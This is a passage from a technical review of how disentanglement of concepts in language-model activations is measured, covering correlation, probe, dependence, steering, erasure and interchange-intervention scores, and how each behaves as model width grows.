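Sparse autoencoders extract features without a list of concepts, and the features depend on the dictionary. If we have sentences labelled for tense, sentiment and other concepts, we can compare the labels with the activations directly, without a dictionary. Most published measures of disentanglement do this, but Locatello and colleagues found systematic differences between the seven measures they applied to the same image models. The differences came both from how each measure defines disentanglement and from how it estimates the relation between factors and coordinates.

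### The standard scores

Suppose we know the values of d factors for each of n test sentences, and the representation r has m coordinates. The mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, pairs each factor with a different coordinate and averages the sizes of their correlations:

MCC = (1/d) max Σ |corr(zᵢ, r_π(i))|,

where π is the pairing and the maximum is over all possible pairings. The clean code for tense and sentiment scores 1. After the 45-degree rotation, every coordinate has a correlation of 0.71 with each factor (ignoring signs), so the best pairing scores 0.71. MCC therefore assumes that the factors should come back up to order and scale. A version that correlates ranks also allows an increasing or decreasing function of each factor.

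R² measures how well a linear probe predicts a factor on sentences it was not trained on:

R² = 1 − (the probe's mean squared error) / (the factor's variance),

averaged over the factors. It is 1 for both the clean and the rotated code, because it allows any invertible linear map. Li and colleagues match the two scores to their theorems in this way. They report MCC where they expect to recover individual factors and R² where they expect to recover the factors only as a group.

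DCI, which Eastwood and Williams introduced in 2018, stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. It trains a probe for each factor and records how much the probe relies on each coordinate. Let aᵢⱼ be coordinate i's share of the probe for factor j, so that the shares for each factor add up to 1. For a linear probe, we can use the sizes of the weights after giving every coordinate the same variance. The scores are

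Dᵢ = 1 − H(row i)/log d, Cⱼ = 1 − H(column j)/log m, and Iⱼ = 1 − (the probe's error for factor j).

Before computing the entropy H, we rescale each row to add up to 1. H is zero if one entry has all the weight. The overall D is an average over coordinates, weighted by each coordinate's share of the total importance, while C and I are plain averages. D is a graded version of modularity, and C is a graded version of compactness.

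In the clean code, each probe uses one coordinate, and all three scores are 1. In the rotated code, each probe uses both coordinates equally, so D and C are 0 while I is still 1. The slanted code, (t + 0.6s, 0.8s), shows that D can penalize the wrong coordinate. Only the first coordinate mixes the factors, but the tense probe also uses the second to cancel the 0.6s term. DCI therefore scores the first coordinate as pure and the second as mixed, and the overall D is 0.45.

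Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, added two scores. Size, S, is d/m. Explicitness, E, measures how simple a probe can be and still read the factors. To compute it, we train probes of increasing capacity and plot their error against capacity. If A is the area between this curve and its lowest point, then

E = 1 − A / (½ × range of capacities × (baseline error − best possible error)).

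E is 1 if the simplest probe already does as well as any other, and 0 if the error falls in a straight line from the baseline to the best possible value. A linear probe reads both of our codes perfectly, so E is 1 for both.

Eastwood and colleagues also proved that if there are as many coordinates as factors and the probe is linear, D = C = I = 1 means that the coordinates match the factors up to order and sign, once both are scaled to the same variance. With a nonlinear probe and a suitable measure of importance, the same scores mean only that each coordinate is an invertible function of a different factor. If only I and E are 1, and the simplest probe is linear, the coordinates match the factors up to an invertible linear map.

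The mutual information gap, from *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018), compares the two coordinates most informative about a factor. It subtracts the second coordinate's information about the factor from the first's, divides the difference by the factor's entropy, and averages the result over the factors. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), a review, points out that the score checks compactness but not modularity. For example, a code whose first coordinate is t + 2s and whose second is noise has a perfect gap of 1, because the first coordinate determines both factors.

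| Score | Clean code | Rotated by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| MCC | 1 | 0.71 |
| R² from a linear probe | 1 | 1 |
| Disentanglement, D | 1 | 0 |
| Completeness, C | 1 | 0 |
| Informativeness, I | 1 | 1 |
| Explicitness, E | 1 | 1 |
| Size, S | 1 | 1 |
| Mutual information gap | 1 | 0 |

### Testing the scores on codes with known answers

Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning and found that 25 relied on MCC, 9 on R² and 2 on DCI. They then tested the metrics on codes they made by applying formulas to random factors, rather than by training encoders. They therefore knew exactly how each code mixed its factors and could attribute any wrong score to the metric. The codes included rescaled copies of the factors, linear mixtures, codes with missing or duplicated factors, and pure noise. Most tests used five factors and 1,000 samples.

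They wanted a score to have four properties, but none of the scores had all of them. A score should not change if only the correlations between the factors change. It should be 1 if the code recovers everything that can vary freely, and lower if anything is missing. Adding coordinates should not affect it, and a code with no information should score about zero.

MCC fails the correlation test. Suppose a code stores the blends t + 0.5s and 0.5t + s, and tense and sentiment have correlation ρ. The correlation between each factor and its matching coordinate is then

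(1 + 0.5ρ) / √(1.25 + ρ).

The MCC is 0.89 when the factors are uncorrelated, 0.96 in the lopsided restaurant reviews (ρ = 0.6) and 0.99 when ρ = 0.9, although the code mixes the factors to the same degree each time. The 45-degree rotation is an exception because its first coordinate subtracts sentiment from tense, which cancels what they share and lowers the MCC to 0.67 in the lopsided reviews. In the experiments, MCC reached 0.97 for a mixed code. D was better at telling mixed codes from clean ones, but it dropped almost to zero with even moderate mixing, so it could not distinguish moderate from severe cases.

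The team varied the amount of mixing by changing the condition number of the mixing matrix (its largest stretch divided by its smallest), and treated a value of 1 as no mixing. This is not quite right, because every rotation has a condition number of 1, including those that mix the variables. Their results therefore show how the scores respond to uneven stretching combined with rotation.

If a code drops nine of ten independent factors, MCC can still be 1 because it is computed only over matched pairs, but R² falls to about 0.1. The version of DCI that the team analysed gives no weight to a factor that no coordinate predicts, so with unlimited data disentanglement (D) and completeness (C) also stay at 1, and only informativeness (I) falls.

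The opposite problem occurs when a concept on the list is redundant. In one of the team's examples, a circuit's voltage is the product of its current and resistance, so a code that contains current and resistance loses no information by omitting voltage. None of the scores accounted for this. The product ts in our example is also redundant. The clean code determines it exactly, but a linear probe can't predict it at all, so adding ts to the list of concepts would lower the average R² from 1 to 0.67.

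The effect of extra coordinates on the scores depended on the code. For a linear mixture, D rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 coordinates per factor to about 0.80 with 10. For a code that spread each factor over several coordinates without mixing it with the others, MCC fell from about 0.85 with 2 coordinates per factor to about 0.65 with 10. Every score stayed the same only when the extra coordinates were rescaled copies of the factors.

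MCC was also 0.83 for pure noise when the width was half the sample size. R² stayed close to zero for noise and was the most robust score overall, mainly because correlations between factors don't affect it either. But it can't distinguish the clean code from the rotated one, so a high R² is not evidence against coordinate mixing.

### What a wider model gains for free

We can calculate how much of a rise in MCC to expect from width alone. In a sample of n sentences, the correlation between a factor and an unrelated coordinate is typically about ±1/√n. MCC picks the best of m coordinates, and the largest of m such correlations is about √(2 ln m) times as big. The score for a random code is therefore roughly

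√(2 ln m / n).

The table applies this formula to three widths. The first and last are those of the smallest and largest Pythia models.

| Width | 100 test sentences | 1,000 test sentences | 10,000 test sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 1,024 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 5,120 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

With the same 100 sentences and the same list of concepts, the largest model would score about 0.10 higher than the smallest even if neither represented any of the concepts. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) illustrates this general statistical effect with 60 samples, where the largest chance correlation was higher among 6,400 variables than among 800. In a wider model, chance lowers the cosines between directions but raises the MCC, and both changes look like better separation.

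With 1,000 sentences, the free gain is only about 0.03. Joshi and colleagues warn against using MCC whenever the width is more than a tenth of the sample size, but their formula doesn't support a rule based on this ratio, because the number of labelled sentences matters much more than the width. At a ratio of one half, the formula gives 0.48 for a width of 10 with 20 samples, but 0.05 for a width of 4,096 with 8,192 samples. The 0.83 for noise seems to come from a very small sample too, since the values they list for the formula match a width of 10.

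Even with more data, a wider model can still score higher. Suppose it keeps both coordinates of the rotated code and adds two more blends, 0.92t + 0.38s and 0.38t − 0.92s. All four coordinates mix tense with sentiment, and the directions for the two concepts remain perpendicular. But MCC rises from 0.71 to 0.92, because it counts only one matched coordinate per factor. The rise in D for linear mixtures may have a similar cause, since a probe can rely on the purest blends when more are available.

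Completeness depends on width because its formula divides by log m, where m is the width. If a concept is spread evenly over 64 coordinates, C is 0.14 in a model of width 128 and 0.51 in one of width 5,120. Explicitness also tends to rise with width. Eastwood and colleagues trained autoencoders of different widths on photographs of a robot arm that varied in seven factors, and E rose from 0.71 at a width of 7 to 0.93 at a width of 500. They attribute this to the linear probe, which has more parameters when the representation is wider. In the same experiments, the raw pixels had a D of 0.84 with one kind of probe and 0.22 with another. A VAE designed to disentangle factors had a D of 0.39 with the first probe.

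Width can also lower MCC. Suppose the activations are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and a linear probe can read a concept perfectly along a random direction. Even with unlimited data, the best single coordinate's correlation with the concept is about 0.25 at a width of 128 and about 0.05 at 5,120. The probe works equally well at both widths, but the concept's direction is spread over more coordinates in the wider model.

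R² avoids most of these problems if we compute it on new sentences. But as we saw with superposition, it can still rise with width even if the model stores the same features.

Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting each score alongside the score of a random code with the same width and sample size. This corrects for chance correlations but not for the larger number of blends to choose from in a larger model. To correct for that, we could also score random subsets of the larger model's coordinates, each with as many coordinates as the smaller model has.

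### Dependence between two sets of activations

Other scores measure statistical dependence. Let X and Y be two matrices of activations for n inputs, with each column shifted to average zero. They might come from two models, or from the parts of one model that represent two concepts. Guide Labs' independence loss, for example, penalises dependence within a model during training.

The cross-covariance matrix, XᵀY/(n − 1), contains the covariance of every activation in X with every activation in Y. The sum of its squared entries is the linear version of the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, divides this sum by the corresponding quantities within each set:

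CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Canonical correlation analysis, or CCA, instead finds the weighted sum of X's activations and the weighted sum of Y's that correlate most strongly, then the next such pair, and so on.

In the lopsided reviews, the clean code's tense and sentiment activations have a covariance and canonical correlation of 0.6, and an HSIC and CKA of 0.36. All of this dependence comes from the data. If we double the tense activation, HSIC rises to 1.44 while CKA and the canonical correlation stay the same. A model could therefore lower its HSIC just by shrinking its activations.

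A different weakness of CKA is that it depends on the scale of unrelated activations. Adding an unrelated activation with variance 1 to X lowers CKA to 0.25, and multiplying that activation by ten lowers it to 0.004, although the tense activation predicts sentiment as well as before. The largest canonical correlation stays at 0.6 throughout. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) explain in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that rotations leave all three scores unchanged, uniform rescaling changes only HSIC, and only CCA is unchanged by every invertible linear map.

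Researchers disagree about which of these behaviours is best. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reviews the argument that a score should ignore any invertible linear map because the next layer can undo it. This fits the theorem that next-token predictions determine the last layer only up to such a map. But Kornblith and colleagues point out that training is sensitive to linear maps. They also proved that when a representation's width is at least the number of inputs, a score that ignores all invertible linear maps can't distinguish between full-rank representations. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adds that batch normalisation, a common operation in image networks, is an invertible linear map that changes a network's behaviour.

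The linear scores can also miss dependence. With balanced data, the two coordinates of the rotated code are dependent but have zero covariance, so HSIC, CKA and the canonical correlation are all zero. Versions of HSIC that replace the products of activations with a suitable nonlinear measure of similarity can detect this dependence, and with unlimited data they are zero only if the two sets are independent.

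All of these scores rise by chance as width increases. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) proved in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that for two independent sets of m uncorrelated activations with variance 1, measured on n inputs, the expected sum of squared covariances is m²/(n − 1). The corresponding CKA is about m/(n + m). With 1,000 inputs, this CKA is 0.11 at a width of 128 and 0.84 at 5,120. The effect is smaller in real models, whose activations vary mostly along a few directions.

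CCA is even more sensitive. According to *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support* (2016), if the two widths add up to d more than n, then d canonical correlations always equal exactly 1. Two unrelated sets of 600 activations measured on 1,000 inputs would have 200 perfect correlations. For a related reason, *Finding the needle in high-dimensional haystack* (2018), a tutorial on CCA, warns against comparing canonical correlations across analyses with different numbers of variables.

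This bias makes larger models look more entangled if the sets that represent two concepts widen with the model. The usual bias in MCC has the opposite effect. Gröger and colleagues correct for the bias by shuffling the inputs in one set many times, which destroys any real relation between the sets. They find the score τ that shuffled data exceed only 5% of the time, then replace each score s with (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or with zero if that is negative.

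The correction weakened the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a well-known claim that models' representations become more alike as the models become more capable, even between models of images and models of text. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability was 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. Part of the original trend came from taking the most similar pair of layers, since deeper models have more pairs to choose from. A study that reports each model's best layer for separating concepts would have the same problem.

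Larger models still agreed more about which inputs are close neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the neighbour scores and CKA differ in both what they compare and how local they are, which makes the contrast hard to interpret. Either way, agreement between models is only statistical identifiability.

### Factors that cause one another

When one factor causes another, a representation of the first will predict the second without encoding it separately. Yao and colleagues argue that R² and MCC are then the wrong tests. If z₂ = az₁ + e, where e is independent noise, a perfect copy of z₁ predicts z₂ with an R² of

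a²Var(z₁) / (a²Var(z₁) + Var(e)).

This can be close to 1 if the noise is small, so R² reflects the relation between the factors as well as the quality of the code.

In a simulation, a model trained to represent only the first of three related factors had an R² of 0.998 for that factor, but also 0.75 and 0.80 for the other two. Deliberately mixing the other two factors into its representation lowered their R² to 0.54 and 0.66, so someone judging by R² might have concluded that the contaminated version was better separated.

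Their alternative is the test described earlier, which holds the other factors fixed and counts unexpected results. They call this count the T-MEX score. In the lopsided reviews, the tense coordinate of the clean code helps predict sentiment. But among present-tense sentences it is constant, so it adds no information about sentiment and passes. The first coordinate of the rotated code still varies with sentiment among present-tense sentences, so it fails. The score is 0 for the clean code and 2 for the rotated one. In the simulation it averaged 0.12 for the original model and 2.00 for the contaminated one. With two relations that should be absent and a 5% error rate for each test, even a perfect model would average up to 0.1.

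The test would be hard to apply to a language model, because we would need labels for every related concept and enough sentences with each combination of them. The number of tests also grows with the model's width. For 27 concepts, there are 3,456 tests at a width of 128 and 138,240 at a width of 5,120. At a 5% error rate, noise alone could produce up to about 170 false positives at the smaller width and 6,900 at the larger. Yao and colleagues recommend adjusting for the number of tests.

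The table compares the scores, none of which can detect off-target effects, since that requires changing the activations.

| Score | What it detects | What leaves it unchanged | How it moves with width alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | Whether each factor has one closely matching coordinate | Reordering and rescaling coordinates | Chance level rises as √(2 ln m / n); a wider choice of blends raises it, but spreading a concept over more coordinates lowers it |
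| R² from a linear probe | Whether the factors are linearly readable | Any invertible linear map | Near zero for noise on new data; rises if interference falls |
| D (DCI) | Whether probes for different factors use different coordinates | Reordering and rescaling coordinates | Rose from 0.42 to 0.80 for a linear mixture |
| C (DCI) | Whether each probe uses few coordinates | Reordering and rescaling coordinates | Rises if a concept uses the same number of coordinates |
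| E (DCI-ES) | Whether simple probes are enough | Any invertible linear map, if the simplest probe is linear | Rose from 0.71 to 0.93 in autoencoders |
| Mutual information gap | Whether one coordinate holds most of the information about a factor | Reordering coordinates; an invertible function of each | Falls if new coordinates duplicate a factor |
| Linear HSIC | Covariance between two sets of activations | Rotations | Chance level rises as m²/n |
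| Linear CKA | The same, relative to the variation within each set | Rotations and uniform rescaling | Chance level is about m/(n + m) |
| CCA | The strongest linear relations between two sets | Any invertible linear map | Rises; some correlations are exactly 1 if n is below the combined width |
| T-MEX | Whether a coordinate depends on a factor when the others are fixed | An invertible function of each coordinate | The number of false alarms rises in proportion to m |

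## Measuring entanglement by intervening on the model

To measure off-target effects, we have to change the activations, run the remaining layers and see which concepts change in the output.

Let h be the activations at some layer, and let cⱼ(h) be the log-odds of concept j in the output when the later layers start from h. An intervention Φᵢ, such as adding a steering vector, replaces h with Φᵢ(h) in order to change concept i. Its effect on concept j is

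Sᵢⱼ = the average over inputs of cⱼ(Φᵢ(h)) − cⱼ(h).

Sᵢᵢ is the intended change. For any other concept j, Sᵢⱼ is the off-target effect of i on j.

Even if we can read two concepts separately, we may not be able to change them separately. Suppose we steer by adding αvᵢ, where vᵢ is the direction for concept i. A probe for concept j with weights wⱼ gives the same reading as before if wⱼ·vᵢ = 0. The output's log-odds for concept j, cⱼ, stay the same to first order in α if gⱼ·vᵢ = 0, where gⱼ is the gradient of cⱼ. The vectors wⱼ and gⱼ can differ because we fit the probe to labels without using the later layers.

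In the earlier example, later layers add half of the tense coordinate to sentiment. The sentiment probe has weights (0, 1), but the gradient of the output's sentiment is (0.5, 1), so steering with (2, 0) had an off-target effect that the probe could not detect. Adding (2, −1) instead changes the tense by the same amount but leaves the output's sentiment unchanged, since 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0. An off-target effect therefore depends on the intervention as well as the model, and a large one may only mean that we steered in the wrong direction.

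### Steering four concepts

Mueller and colleagues compared the two kinds of evidence on the same features. They used a grammar to generate about 382,000 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each labelled for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They could control how strongly two labels, such as science and positive sentiment, were correlated in the training data by repeating some sentences more often than others.

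They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. These included ReLU and TopK SAEs and the sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE), which learns from the differences between the activations of two sentences. They also trained linear probes and tested public SAEs that others had trained on ordinary text.

The probes matched the labels best until the correlation between the two labels in the training data reached 0.9. The SSAE's scores were lower but stayed steady even when the labels were completely correlated. All the SAEs scored high on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness but low on completeness, so most features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. A probe's accuracy typically levelled off at about ten features.

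From these scores, the team expected that steering a single feature might fail to change its own concept but would rarely change others. They took the feature most correlated with each concept value, set it to five times its highest activation in the training data, and added back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Probes on the model's last layer then measured the change in the log-odds of every concept value. Two scores summarise the results:

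selectivity of i = |Sᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Sᵢⱼ| and independence of i = |Sᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Sⱼᵢ|.

Both sums run over the values of the other concepts, so for "positive" they leave out "neutral" and "negative". Selectivity is high if steering feature i mostly changes concept i. Independence is high if concept i changes mostly when we steer feature i. Neither sum includes the target, so both scores can exceed 1. The table shows the averages over all concept values.

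| Dictionary | Correlation in training data | Selectivity, Pythia-70M | Selectivity, Gemma-2-2B | Independence, Pythia-70M | Independence, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.72 |

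Steering raised the target concept, but at a selectivity of 0.25, the changes in other concepts add up to four times the intended change, and even at 0.84 they slightly exceed it. Some single features were more selective, with scores of up to 1.29.

One likely reason for the contrast with the disentanglement scores is that the two measurements use different parts of the SAE. The disentanglement score depends on when the encoder activates a feature, while steering adds the feature's direction from the dictionary, which may also point partly towards other concepts. The choice of feature also matters. Mueller and colleagues cite Arad and colleagues' finding that the features that best detect a concept in the input are rarely the ones that best control it in the output. When Mueller and colleagues instead chose features by their estimated effect on the output, the changes were much larger but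 slightly less selective.

### What a selectivity score depends on

Suppose that steering the "positive" feature raises the log-odds of positive sentiment by 2, and changes the log-odds of each of the eight values of voice, tense and domain by 0.3. The selectivity is 2/(8 × 0.3) = 0.83. If we also label the sentences for formality and for whether they mention a person, we add four values. If each of these also changes by 0.3, the selectivity falls to 2/(12 × 0.3) = 0.56, although neither the model nor the intervention has changed.

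We can avoid this by dividing by the average off-target change instead of the sum, which gives 6.7 in both cases. The null baseline also depends on the list. With these four concepts, an intervention that changed every log-odds by the same amount would have an average selectivity of about 0.13, so the averages in the table are two to seven times this baseline.

Comparisons between models therefore need the same list of concepts. Mueller's two models share a list, but they show no consistent trend with size. Averaged over the six rows, selectivity falls from 0.46 for Pythia to 0.40 for the much larger Gemma, while independence rises from 0.42 to 0.48.

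The team also steered two features at once, at strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum activation. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an R² of 0.98 or more in every case. This makes the effects predictable, but they need not be selective. Steering tense could raise sentiment by 1 every time, and the effects would still add. For the SSAE, additivity is nearly automatic, because the team trained it on the model's last layer and used linear probes on that layer. The result is more informative for the other dictionaries, which the team trained on a middle layer.

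These experiments cover only four concepts, in sentences from a narrow grammar, and the main results come from probes on the last layer rather than from the text that the models write. The team checked that each probe was accurate on its own concept and no better than chance on the others, but only for ordinary activations. Setting a feature to five times its usual maximum may produce activations unlike any the probes were trained on, so some of the apparent off-target effects could be probe errors.

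### Erasing a concept

Another way to test whether concepts are separate is to remove one from the activations and check what else is lost. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, split the activation space into a subspace for a concept and the rest, then train probes on each part. The subspace contains the concept if probes can predict the concept from inside the subspace (retention) but not from outside it (leakage). It is disentangled from another concept if probes make many errors when predicting the other concept from inside the subspace (purity) but few from outside it (interference).

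They applied these tests to BERT, a language model that represents a whole text as one vector, using short biographies labeled with one of 28 professions and one of two genders. They found each subspace with LEACE, an erasure method that prevents any linear probe from reading the concept in the data used to fit the method. The table gives the best possible value of each measure in brackets.

| Measure | Gender subspace | Profession subspace |
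|---|---|---|
| Retention: accuracy on the concept inside | 99.3% (99.1%) | 76.0% (74.7%) |
| Leakage: accuracy on the concept outside | 58.6% (53.5%) | 30.0% (30.0%) |
| Purity: error on the other concept inside | 70.0% (70.0%) | 26.6% (46.5%) |
| Interference: error on the other concept outside | 26.5% (25.3%) | 15.1% (0.9%) |

Erasing gender hardly affects profession, but erasing profession raises the error on gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. The main reason for this asymmetry is that the gender subspace has only one dimension, while separating 28 professions can take up to 27. Erasing profession can therefore remove many more dimensions, which makes it more likely to damage the other concept. Some of the overlap may also come from the biographies, since professions differ in their proportions of men and women.

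A probe could read gender from 28 random dimensions with 95.4% accuracy, so the profession subspace contains much less gender information than a random subspace of about the same size. But removing the random dimensions left the error on gender at 0.9%. Compared with a random subspace, the profession subspace therefore looks well separated when measured by purity but entangled when measured by interference.

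The choice of method matters just as much. When Naowarat and colleagues defined the gender subspace with an ordinary probe's weights, retention was again 99.3%, but leakage was 98.7%. BERT stores gender redundantly, so another probe can still predict gender after the direction used by the first is erased.

Containment and disentanglement can also conflict. In HuBERT, a speech model of width 768, the team estimated a subspace for the speaker's identity from 1,172 voices and tested it on new voices. When the subspace had 40 dimensions, a probe could still identify speakers 39.7% of the time from what lay outside it. Expanding the subspace to 500 dimensions reduced this to 6.9%, but the subspace then held much more information about speech sounds, and the error in reading them from it fell from 89.0% to 30.2%.

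Naowarat and colleagues warn that the scores are not directly comparable across models, because they depend on how well probes can read each concept from the full representation. Model width also complicates the comparison, because erasing 28 random dimensions removes on average 22% of the squared length of any given direction at a width of 128, but only 0.5% at a width of 5,120. Interference could therefore fall as models get wider even if the erased subspace had nothing to do with any concept. A fair comparison would subtract the damage from erasing a random subspace of the same dimension.

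### Moving Paris to Asia

An interchange intervention replaces part of the activations for one input with the corresponding part for another. This keeps the new values realistic, whereas steering can push them far beyond their usual range. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) builds a benchmark on this idea, covering cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with four or more attributes.

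Suppose an interpretability method proposes a feature for continent, which may be a subspace or a set of SAE features. We copy the feature's value from "Tokyo" in the prompt "Tokyo is a large city" to "Paris" in the prompt "Paris is in the continent of", and let the model finish the second prompt. If the feature encodes the continent, the model should output "Asia". We then make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak", where the output should still be "French".

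The Cause score is the fraction of prompts about the target attribute for which the answer changes to the other entity's value. The Iso score is the fraction of prompts about other attributes for which the answer stays the same, averaged over those attributes. The overall score is

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso)/2.

Huang and colleagues tested eight methods on Llama-2-7B and reported each method's score at its best layer. Replacing the whole vector scored about 40%. SAE features scored 48.6% on new entities and 46.8% on new prompts. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses interchange interventions to train a subspace that changes the target attribute, and it scored about 57% on both. The best method, multi-task DAS, also trains the subspace to leave other attributes unchanged. It scored 60.1% on new entities and 65.6% on new prompts.

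These scores are less impressive than they look. If the model already answers every prompt correctly, an intervention that does nothing has a Cause of 0 and an Iso of 1, so its overall score is 50%. The SAE features scored below that. Larger features generally had a higher Cause but a lower Iso, so reporting the two separately is more informative.

Some attributes were much harder to separate than others. None of the five supervised methods could separate country from language, or latitude from longitude, but language and continent were separable. City attributes became easier to separate in later layers. Iso for the country feature from multi-task DAS rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

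Some off-target changes may not be mistakes. A city's country determines its continent, so a model that moves Paris to Japan arguably should also move it to Asia, but RAVEL counts this as a failure of isolation. We shouldn't expect zero off-target effects when one attribute implies another, any more than we should expect correlated concepts to be statistically independent.

A later benchmark, *MIB* (2025), found similar differences between attributes, with all five methods it tested on Gemma-2-2B less accurate for country than for continent or language. *SAEBench* (2025) adapts RAVEL to SAEs by training a mask that chooses which features to transfer. Using this version, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports an overall score of 0.717 for an SAE on Gemma-2-2B, with a Cause score of 0.698 and an isolation score of 0.736. The improvement over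 Huang's SAE result may come largely from the mask, since Huang and colleagues selected features with a classifier, though they also used a different model.

Dictionaries with less feature splitting and absorption don't necessarily score higher on RAVEL. *C²R* (2026) describes a training penalty that reduces both, but it left the score about the same.

### Can a flexible search find any concept?

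DAS and similar methods search for a map from activations to concepts that makes interchange interventions work. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if we allow any invertible map, we can match essentially any network to any algorithm that computes the same outputs. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always have different activations and that each output can be produced by some activation vector. A flexible enough map can then work like a lookup table, so that each intervention produces the answer the algorithm requires.

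They also trained such maps on Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person in the story. Nonlinear maps made the interventions work perfectly even in models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. The nonlinear maps failed when the test sentences used names absent from the training sentences.

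RAVEL is partly protected from this problem because DAS uses only rotations and the benchmark includes entities the search has not seen. But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also mislead. It describes a model that represents the gender of a sentence's subject in one direction and controls whether the next verb is singular or plural with another. The model never uses gender to choose between "is" and "are".

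Let d be −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and let the model write "are" if s is positive and "is" if it is negative. "The man next to the counter" might have d = −1 and s = −2. The invertible linear map (d, s) → (d, s − 3d) turns this into (−1, 1). If we replace the first coordinate with a woman's value, 1, and convert back, we get d = 1 and s = 4. The model now writes "are", as if gender controlled the verb, but s changed only because converting back adds 3d to the second coordinate.

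The team found such a "parasite" for gender and verb number in Pythia-1B, using a rotation followed by a linear map on only two coordinates. With the same kind of map, they also found a feature in Llama-3.1-8B that seemed to control whether the model carries a one in two-digit addition. But removing the feature's two dimensions reduced accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1%. This suggests that the model hardly depends on the feature, but the test is not conclusive because a model may have redundant copies of the same information, as BERT does for gender.

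A high RAVEL score could likewise come partly from the search. The risk may increase with width, because the search has more free parameters. A single direction has 127 at a width of 128 and 5,119 at a width of 5,120. To compare models of different sizes, we should run the same search on copies with random weights, test the features on new entities, and check whether erasing them impairs performance on the task.

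### Does separation reduce collateral damage?

The studies described so far measured entanglement in existing models. Wybitul and colleagues varied the entanglement and measured how much damage resulted from making a model unlearn biology. They trained six models of 254 million parameters each on English Wikipedia. All six had the same architecture, width and data, so the differences between them can't come from size.

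In each layer, the team reserved the parameters of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units for biology. Biology articles updated only these parameters, and the model processed a random 10% of the other articles with them switched off. The team used this procedure on the six models for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training.

To check the separation, the team averaged the last layer's activations over each text and compared the distributions of these averages for biology and other topics, using the Variance Entanglement Score, the maximum mean discrepancy and the sliced Wasserstein distance. By all three measures, biology moved further from the other topics as the special training increased, with the largest change between 40% and 60%. Medicine, chemistry and earth science also moved further from unrelated topics, but only a third to a quarter as much.

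The team then applied three unlearning methods to every model and compared the rise in loss on unrelated topics once the loss on biology had risen by 0.4.

| Unlearning method | How it works | Damage in the most entangled model relative to the most disentangled ones |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | Raises the loss on biology while training on other topics | About 4 times |
| Weight divergence regularisation | Moves the weights away from their old values while training on other topics | About 1.3 times |
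| Representation misdirection | Pushes the activations for biology towards random directions and holds the others in place | About 4 times |

The result for weight divergence regularisation is weak because the error ranges overlap. Representation misdirection did very little damage to any of the models, so its fourfold difference is small in absolute terms. Under this method, the model with 20% special training also did about as well as the most disentangled models, which its separation scores would not have predicted.

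This is still the most direct evidence here that entanglement has practical drawbacks, since the data and the unlearning methods were the same for every model. But as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge, their training may have changed other properties too, most obviously where the model stores biology. The procedure was designed to concentrate biology in a few parameters, which could make it easier to remove even if its representations overlapped with others as much as before. The three measures also compare whole topics, so they don't show whether individual concepts within biology have separate directions.

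Image generators show a similar pattern. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, measured the fraction of a concept's region in activation space that related concepts also occupy. Under assumptions about how smoothly the images depend on the activations, they proved that reliably erasing a concept must disturb other concepts in proportion to this overlap. None of the 13 unlearning methods they tested both erased a concept thoroughly and preserved related concepts.

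With the most thorough method, the score for preserving neighbours was 32 for castles (overlap 0.27) and 2 for dogs (overlap 0.89). Dogs and castles differ in many other ways, though, so this comparison is less controlled than one between models that differ only in their training.

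## Guide Labs' finding that entanglement falls with compute

Few of the experiments on steering and erasure compare models of different sizes. Guide Labs trained a series of models with increasing compute and measured how well each separated its concepts. The company's technical report of June 2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, makes the most explicit claim that representations become more disentangled with scale. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) kept this conclusion when they revised the report in August under the same title. The evidence for separation is mainly a single score, the independence loss, which can also fall for reasons unrelated to disentanglement.

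### A model with labelled concepts

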